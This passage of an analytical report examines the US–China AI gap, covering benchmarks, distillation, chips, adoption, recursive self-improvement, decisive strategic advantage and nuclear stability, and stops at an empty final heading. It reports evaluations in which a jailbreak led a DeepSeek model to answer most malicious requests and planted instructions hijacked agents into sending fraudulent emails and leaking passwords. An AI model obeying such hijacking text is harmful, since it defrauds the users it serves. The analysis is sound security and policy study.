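
The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on science questions and school mathematics, where every score is high. They fall far behind on the private programming test and on the cyber tests, where a model must carry out a long task by itself. This difference between tests helps explain why developers and CAISI disagree about the size of the gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI found it roughly equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In cyber work it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026.

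CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on each long task. This makes the comparison fair on cost, but it may penalise a model that succeeds by working longer. Qwen 3.8-Max seems to be such a model. On Artificial Analysis's test of office work, it needed 64 steps per task, up from 14 for its predecessor.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 only on cyber skills. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, it never achieved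 the most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker likes, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws.

The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Party argued that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cyber. They relied on the September report that Zhipu's newest model was comparable to Mythos Preview. By the committees' own dates, that report came five months after Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back, so the gap had narrowed, but by less than their wording suggests.

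### Malicious requests and official narratives

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into ignoring its rules, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. This is the evaluation's most quoted result, but it does not show how often the model complies without a jailbreak. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that the models handled while working as agents. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and passed on users' passwords.

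GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, resisted misuse better. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of 31 published hijacking methods worked on it. But it never refused to help build a working attack when the request had no openly criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. In this test, the American models ran with their makers' extra filters switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would on a user's own computer. This realistically tests what an attacker can download, but it doesn't compare the models separately from the filters.

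iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports that the 2025 study also used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics to test whether the models repeated official Chinese narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party claims as the American models. CAISI later put a larger set of questions to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers matched about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent when it was asked in English.

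CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing such results, so it has released no comparable figures for Kimi K3, even though its tasks under a White House plan include studying censorship in Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Party, asked the commerce secretary to explain why publication had stopped, and noted that the centre had lost two directors since April.

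### Models the public cannot use

Comparisons of public models leave out systems that developers keep private. In spring 2026, the forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at less than two months "when you don't count Mythos". But Mythos Preview already existed, and it scored 57 per cent on CAISI's test of browser attacks, compared with 41 per cent for the best public model in CAISI's table. In a race where AI helps build better AI, a company's best internal model matters more than the one it sells.

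Chinese developers may hold models back too. Reuters' report on the export talks in July mentioned unreleased Chinese systems. Public scores probably still understate the American lead, because American companies have more compute to spare for models they do not sell.

### What distillation explains

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts of what it detected, and they don't measure how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

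The House committees believe much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the model's weak cyber results. American developers block many requests for help with attacks, so anyone copying their models would collect few good examples of such help.

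The copied text is small compared with a model's full training data. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion, roughly 500 times as many. The copied text could still matter, because companies would mostly use it at the end of training, when a much smaller number of good examples can teach a model how to plan or use tools. Measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which nobody outside these companies can do. A middle view, like thezvi's judgment that Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", seems the most reasonable.

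A developer can distill only a model that it can query, so it cannot use distillation to copy a model that a rival keeps private. Distillation helps a developer follow its rivals closely but does little to help it overtake them.

### Chips

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 would have 4 per cent of the total processing power of those Nvidia produces, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. He multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the power of each chip, using the companies' published plans for chip power and generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could manufacture. The percentage falls because he expected Nvidia's output and the power of its chips to grow faster than Huawei's.

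The estimate leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers, so it is too low for China as a whole. It also doesn't reflect that Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. In 2025 Huawei's system of 384 chips had nearly twice the processing power of Nvidia's system of 72, but used about four times as much electricity. Connecting more chips can give one Chinese developer a powerful machine, but it doesn't increase the number of chips in the country.

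Chinese developers also use chips that were not made in China. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in favour of tighter controls, collects several newer figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total equivalent to about two million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes a quarter of China's AI compute to chips rented abroad. The two shares can't safely be added, because they come from different groups and may not refer to the same total. American officials have also approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. If all of these had arrived and were roughly as powerful as an H100, they would have increased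 the 2025 total by almost half. Chinese developers therefore have much more compute than Huawei's output suggests, though how much more depends on US policy.

### Adoption at home and abroad

The agency that compiles China's official internet statistics counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 43 per cent of the population. But Microsoft estimated that about 16 per cent of working-age people in China used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 28 per cent in the United States. Microsoft works partly from data on its own products, which fewer people use in China, so it may miss many users of Chinese apps. The Chinese agency probably counts more people who have tried the technology only once or twice.

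Comparable figures for businesses are scarcer. A quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, but that is a target and does not cover the same things as the Census figure. The ChinaTechNews commentary asserts that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. China is clearly ahead in factory automation. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics, though most of those robots do not run frontier models.

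Chinese companies do best abroad with open-weight models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, slightly more than American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, Chinese open models rose from about 1 per cent of use in late 2024 to almost 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because it attracts customers who compare prices and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Not every Chinese release becomes popular. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 per cent of the downloads that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had in the same period.

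Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. CNAS found them up to 17 times cheaper than similar American ones on OpenRouter and other platforms. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Wide use has so far brought Chinese developers little money. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while OpenAI's was about $13 billion.

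### Whether the second premise holds

The evidence supports the view that Chinese developers are near the frontier, but it does not show that they have reached it, except on particular tasks such as Kimi K3's website design. A lag of several months matters little for the dangers that CNAS stresses, such as cyberattacks, but it could be decisive if the first developer to reach some level of AI would gain a permanent lead.

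The measures conflict most over compute. Anthropic argues that chips are the most important ingredient, yet China is only months behind in models even though its leading chipmaker has 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Imported and rented chips, distillation and efficient engineering explain part of this. Another reason is that training one excellent model takes only a fraction of a large country's chips, while serving it to hundreds of millions of people, or running thousands of experiments to improve the next one, takes far more. A chip shortage may therefore limit how widely China can use AI, and the models it keeps private, more than it limits the public test scores that dominate the debate.

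## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

The argument's third premise is that even a small lead in AI may grow into lasting power. If new abilities instead spread within a year and both countries ended up with the same tools, a lag of four to eight months would matter little.

### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as enough technological and other advantages for "complete world domination". The holder might not use it, but one that did could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough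 today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

Most leads fall far short of lasting dominance. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models was temporary. It released its first one in September 2024, and DeepSeek came close to matching it four months later. A first-mover advantage outlasts the technical lead that produced it. For example, many programmers still write for Nvidia's chips partly because they learned Nvidia's tools first. The United States has had economic primacy, meaning the world's largest economy, for more than a century, but it could not dictate to the Soviet Union or win in Vietnam.

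The size of the lead needed for lasting dominance depends on who holds it. In a guest section of KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. A large state would need a much smaller rise. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, so a fivefold rise in its productivity would let it match everyone else combined, if nobody else improved. It might need less than that, since a state that could defeat every rival army would not have to outproduce the rest of the world. This is one reason the Party's power over companies matters so much to the argument.

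### How AI improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, engineers use a model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its successor. The successor does this work better, so the model after it arrives sooner or improves by more, and the cycle repeats. In the full version, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group thinks this is not yet possible but may be getting close.

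Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics. If A is an AI system's capability, the standard model gives its rate of growth as

dA/dt = k·A^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, capability heads for infinity at a fixed date. Few researchers, if any, expect it to get there, but the curve could still describe part of the climb.

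In the economic models that Ord reviews, r depends on two opposing effects. Extra researchers speed up progress, but less than proportionally because they duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, measures how much they add. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, which β measures. When AI does the research, making the model more efficient effectively adds researchers, since the same chips can run more copies of it. In these models, r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β, so that the added AI researchers more than make up for the harder problems. If λ is 0.7, r is 1.3 when β is 0.4, but 0.8 when β is 0.9, which makes growth slower than exponential.

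Ord thinks growth towards infinity is less likely than this equation suggests, because improvement comes in rounds and each round takes time. If the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But if rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit before any given date. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. He considers it plausible that exponential growth at human speed will accelerate, then become faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off.

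### How much AI research AI does now

According to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, a leading AI developer, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase in May. Anthropic also regularly tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

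Claude is weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic asked its models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. The models did better only about 20 per cent of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a later and broader measure. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none. Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its records, which Claude itself graded.

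The best outside check comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative.

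Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. A single doubling of pace does not show that the acceleration compounds, because it could also be a one-time shift from a slow exponential to a faster one. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones, which makes compounding more plausible but does not prove it.

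### A leader six months ahead

If two developers follow the same path six months apart, the leader's advantage in capability depends on how quickly capability grows along that path. A six-month gap is realistic, since KatjaGrace's summary mentions historical projects that led their nearest rivals by a few months to a few years.

| How capability grows | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
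|---|---|
| In a straight line from zero | 2 after one year, 1.11 after five years |
| Doubling every six months | 2 at all times |
| In proportion to 1/(time left before a limit date) | 1.5 when the leader has twelve months left, 3 at three months, 7 at one month |

On the straight line, the leader has 12 months of progress to the follower's 6 after one year, and 60 to 54 after five. The lead is still six months, but the leader's relative advantage shrinks. On the third curve, which is Ord's equation with r equal to 2, a leader one month from its limit date is seven times as capable as a follower seven months from its own.

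Ord's sequence of phases gives a more dramatic result without capability ever becoming infinite. If the leader's doubling time suddenly fell from six months to one, it would double six times before the follower reached the same point, making it 64 times as capable as the follower. Once the leader hit a plateau, however, the follower would catch up within six months if it could reach the same level, so the leader would have only that long to make its advantage permanent.

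These ratios also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord points out that chess programs' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. An AI seven times as capable on some index would not necessarily make an army seven times as strong.

A lag measured in months can also understate a growing gap. If the leader doubles its pace for a year while the follower keeps to the old one, the gap grows from six months of old-pace progress to eighteen. But the follower will then be at the level the leader passed nine months earlier, so the usual estimate of the lag would rise only from six months to nine. The warning in November that Chinese models might fall nine months behind fits this pattern, though it also fits a shortage of chips. Either way, a steady lag in months is weak evidence that the leader is not pulling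 away.

### The case for a short window

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies have limited time to secure a 12-to-24-month lead. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which lead to better methods, and those methods make each chip more productive. The company expects this cycle to speed up as models take over the research. Under full recursive self-improvement, it says, the pace of progress would depend entirely on compute and on how quickly AI systems found more efficient methods.

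In Ord's equations, research progress is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, so if λ is one half, ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. A country with more compute would therefore pull ahead of one that knew the same methods. On this reasoning, though, the United States is more likely than China to gain a decisive advantage. It leads in compute, and in Rhodium Group's scenarios it has 3 to 17 times as much as China in 2030. To gain such an advantage, the Party would need to obtain far more chips or find a way to do without them.

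*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among the writers who think the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. The comparison supports the idea that a technological lead can win a war quickly. It gives weaker support to the idea of lasting dominance, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

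The hawks whom Rhodium Group describes believe that full recursive self-improvement may be months away and that any delay in tightening chip controls could give the lead to China. They add that if the technology is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and other opponents of tighter controls treat self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI. Both groups include companies whose income depends on which view prevails.

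Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman asked in January 2026 whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) treats this question as decisive and answers that progress had stalled. Developments since February have made that answer out of date. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and METR found faster progress in the autumn. The conditional argument in the paper's title still holds, because tight controls are easier to justify if a few years' delay would decide who gains a permanent advantage.

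Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage, not a final victory. It objects to the word "race" because that suggests a finish line. Its claim is weaker than Bostrom's decisive advantage, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that if China led, projects associated with the Party would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

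### Diffusion, factories and theft

The best-developed objection comes from Jeffrey Ding, whose criticism of Anthropic's claim about first access to Mythos appeared above. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which improve many industries at once. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that how much a country gained from these technologies depended less on inventing them first than on spreading them widely through its economy, with the help of large numbers of trained engineers.

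General-purpose technologies can take decades to produce their largest economic gains. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories made their largest gains from electricity only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Ding reports in ChinAI that he found similarly long delays for more than ten general-purpose technologies. Armies also took decades to electrify, and the main effects were in communications, transport and logistics, more than in dramatic new weapons.

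Anthropic says a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding traces this claim to a discussion of weapons development during the war in Ukraine, and cites evidence that AI's role in drones there has been exaggerated. He also doubts that China would spread AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at about half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers.

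Production is another obstacle. Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, notes that turning a better model into a fleet of drones requires obtaining minerals, building factories, training crews and moving equipment to the fighting. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who similarly note that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production. If factories are the bottleneck, China is better placed to compete with the United States than its chip supply suggests, because it is far ahead in factory automation.

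A lead can also disappear through espionage, since spies can steal even private models that rivals cannot distill. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. But the thief would still need chips. A stolen model running on a tenth as much hardware can do perhaps a tenth as many experiments, so theft would temporarily close the gap in models but not in the speed of research.

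### Whether AI can speed up its own spread

Ding's history might be a poor guide if AI removes the causes of delay. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can itself rewrite a company's software, draft new procedures and train the staff. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

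Early evidence from software supports the reply. Epoch AI would normally expect the leading developers' revenue growth to slow as their products mature, but it sped up in 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Programmers can adopt AI more easily than most, though, because they can install a new tool in minutes and test its work automatically. Epoch AI also considers the possibility that coding agents have caused only a temporary surge.

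Ding answers the reply with an example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and their main job became designing the conditions in which the AI agents worked. He argues that if three specialists had to reorganise their work this much, a whole army or economy will need a long time to adapt. The example is less conclusive than he suggests, because better agents may leave less to clean up.

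Anthropic concedes part of the objection in *When AI builds itself*, which argues that full self-improvement would not immediately change industrial production or how societies organise themselves, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with four for design and software and six for factories, testing and training. Even if AI cut the first part to nothing, the programme would still take six years. A cyberattack has no comparable second part, so AI can plausibly bring a sudden advantage in hacking long before it changes the balance in ships, aircraft and factories.

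### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It also had by far the largest economy, with about half the world's industrial output. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and Mao's armies conquered most of China.

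All three obstacles from the case against a short window were present during the American nuclear monopoly. The United States built bombs slowly at first and had about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. The air force had few bombers able to carry them and few trained crews. Espionage then shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb programme, gave Moscow the design that Soviet engineers copied for their first device. American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first device in 1953.

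The American nuclear monopoly differs from a lead in AI because a bomb doesn't help to design a better bomb, so nothing like recursive self-improvement widened the lead. The United States also never tried to use its advantage to the full. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's summary, one reader argues that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another doubts this, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The monopoly is thus good evidence that a large technological lead does not bring dominance by itself. It is weaker evidence about whether a more ruthless country could turn such a lead into dominance, which is what people who fear the Party worry about.

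The nuclear arms race after 1949 is stronger evidence that a high ratio does not amount to dominance. In 1960 the United States still had more than ten times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but it could not be sure of destroying every Soviet warhead before some were launched in retaliation. A 7-fold or 64-fold lead in AI capability would bring dominance only if it let the leader do something that its rivals could neither survive nor respond to.

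## AI, the military balance and nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI would be most dangerous if it let one nuclear power destroy another's weapons before they could be launched, or made a government fear that such an attack was imminent. The fourth premise, that AI's power endangers peace, depends largely on how likely either is. The premise also covers wars that would start without nuclear weapons, especially over Taiwan.

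### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to rush into an arms build-up. Specialists call the first part crisis stability. If both sides in a confrontation know that an attacked country could still destroy the attacker's cities, neither gains by going first. The second part, arms-race stability, concerns the longer term. A country that is sure it could retaliate has little need to answer each new weapon with more of its own. Both depend on a secure second strike, meaning that enough of a country's weapons would survive any attack to make attacking it not worthwhile.

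The Pentagon's 2025 survey put China's stockpile in the low 600s of nuclear warheads and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700 and usually keeps eight or more missile submarines at sea. A technology for finding and destroying nuclear weapons would therefore threaten China's arsenal sooner than America's, and the United States also leads in AI. CNAS (2025) describes a shift from a two-sided nuclear order to a more volatile three-sided one among the United States, Russia and China, in which a build-up against one rival can alarm the other.

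In a chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will end this mutual vulnerability. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by countries with far larger armies. Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could usually win. Nuclear powers, he argues, are more like bidders in an auction. Each bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. To change this, AI would have to provide either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

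### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because the enemy does not know where they are. AI could help find them by picking out faint patterns in sound recordings, radar and satellite images, and by combining data from more sensors than human analysts could follow. But an attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once to prevent retaliation.

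If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Against 100 mobile launchers, even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each gives only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. One surviving American submarine can carry about 90 warheads. The attempts might not be independent, however, because a breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once, and one software fault could make the whole attack fail.

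No government has publicly shown that it can follow all of an opponent's submarines. During the Cold War the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, and the Soviet Union responded by building quieter ones and keeping its missile submarines in defended waters near home. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks. A later US Air Force survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one, and some of the targets they hit were decoys. Modern image recognition would do better, but AI can also help design decoys.

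Fearon draws partly on RAND's Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data may be too hard for any computer when an enemy is determined to deceive. Defenders could also keep bombers in the air, bury spare weapons, or move missile submarines into large lakes, where no hostile navy could follow. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. An AI could simulate one millions of times, but its owner could not check the simulation against a real attack.

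### Missile defence

AI could improve missile defence by telling warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors faster. A defence that could never stop a full attack can still upset stability, because it may only have to stop the warheads left after a first strike. Suppose an American strike destroyed 90 per cent of 600 Chinese warheads, and a defence then stopped 90 per cent of the remaining 60. The six that got through would still be a catastrophe for the United States, but if both rates held, China would need 6,000 warheads to land the 60 that would have got through without the defence. It might start building more even if the United States had no intention of attacking.

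Existing defences are far from this level. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, intended to stop a small North Korean attack, and they have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests. President Trump's 2025 Golden Dome plan is much more ambitious, but it would still need enough interceptors, however good its software.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely than a disarming strike, because attackers can design their weapons to get past it, for example with more decoys or with missiles that change course in flight. In 2021, China tested a glider that first travelled part of the way around the Earth. Fearon links Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, to Russian worries about American missile defence. He also suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

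That last idea would preserve the ability to retaliate, but thieves could steal a hidden bomb, or the target's police could find one during a crisis. Fearon argues that counter-measures are available even to a state without advanced AI, but he concedes that the arms racing needed to restore a second-strike capability could be costly and dangerous.

### Cyberattack on command systems

An intruder in a nuclear command system might block a launch order, create a false warning or learn where weapons are. No public evidence shows that anyone has broken into a nuclear power's launch system. The usual protection is an air gap, meaning physical separation from outside networks, but air gaps can fail. The American-Israeli Stuxnet worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. Kimi K3's mixed results against a simulated company network suggest that published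 Chinese models are far from being able to carry out such an attack.

Governments can isolate these systems more strictly and use printed tables of random codes. They can also give orders in advance. British missile submarines, for example, carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. Fearon also points out that disabled communications can be repaired, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were finished.

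A more likely danger is that one side misreads an intrusion. Some American satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If China hacked one to slow the defence of Taiwan, officials in Washington might think a nuclear attack was coming. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this problem entanglement. Separating conventional and nuclear systems would reduce the danger but would be expensive.

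### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

AI has already found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when, and did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

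Less than five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described better attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The companies withheld the details of the December findings, which concerned cryptography in use.

Three days before the joint statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of national security systems to replace vulnerable cryptography faster. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). New algorithms cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. Some equipment also has built-in cryptography that cannot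 be changed, so its owners would have to replace the equipment.

If a Chinese developer had found the weaknesses first, officials who heard of the discovery could have used the National Intelligence Law to demand the details and order the developer to keep quiet, even if the 2021 rules on software flaws did not apply. The NSA would then have had less reason to hurry, while Chinese intelligence went on recording foreign messages that it expected to read. Governments have kept such secrets for a long time. In 1974, IBM engineers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Academic researchers published the same method about 16 years later.

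A secret like this might not last as long now. Two American companies found weaknesses separately in the same period, which suggests that any developer with similar models could do so. The weakness could also have exposed China, whose national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, uses elliptic curves, as much Western encryption does. If the weakness lay in elliptic curves, Beijing would have had to either replace SM2, which foreigners would notice, or leave its own messages exposed.

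Washington also had first access, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA used the findings against foreign targets before it issued its warning. The American case shows that the government and the companies eventually told the public to act. It does not show that Beijing would have stayed silent, or that the weaknesses affect any nuclear command system. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that, for defenders, the ability to change algorithms quickly now matters more than trust in any one of them.

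### Faster and more automated decisions

A missile launched from China would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the US coast would take much less. AI could give leaders more time to decide by sorting warning data quickly. But if AI also speeds up the enemy's operations, leaders may feel pressure to act before anyone has checked the AI output.

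In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. An automated system might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, but only if its designers had designed it to allow for sensor errors.

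Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating part of a launch decision, and think automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also worry that leaders may rely too much on AI that an enemy has learned to manipulate. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Those statements don't settle how much the human will know beyond a machine's summary. The best counter-measure to these risks is a force that can survive an attack, because its leaders can wait before deciding whether to launch.

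### Language models in simulated crises

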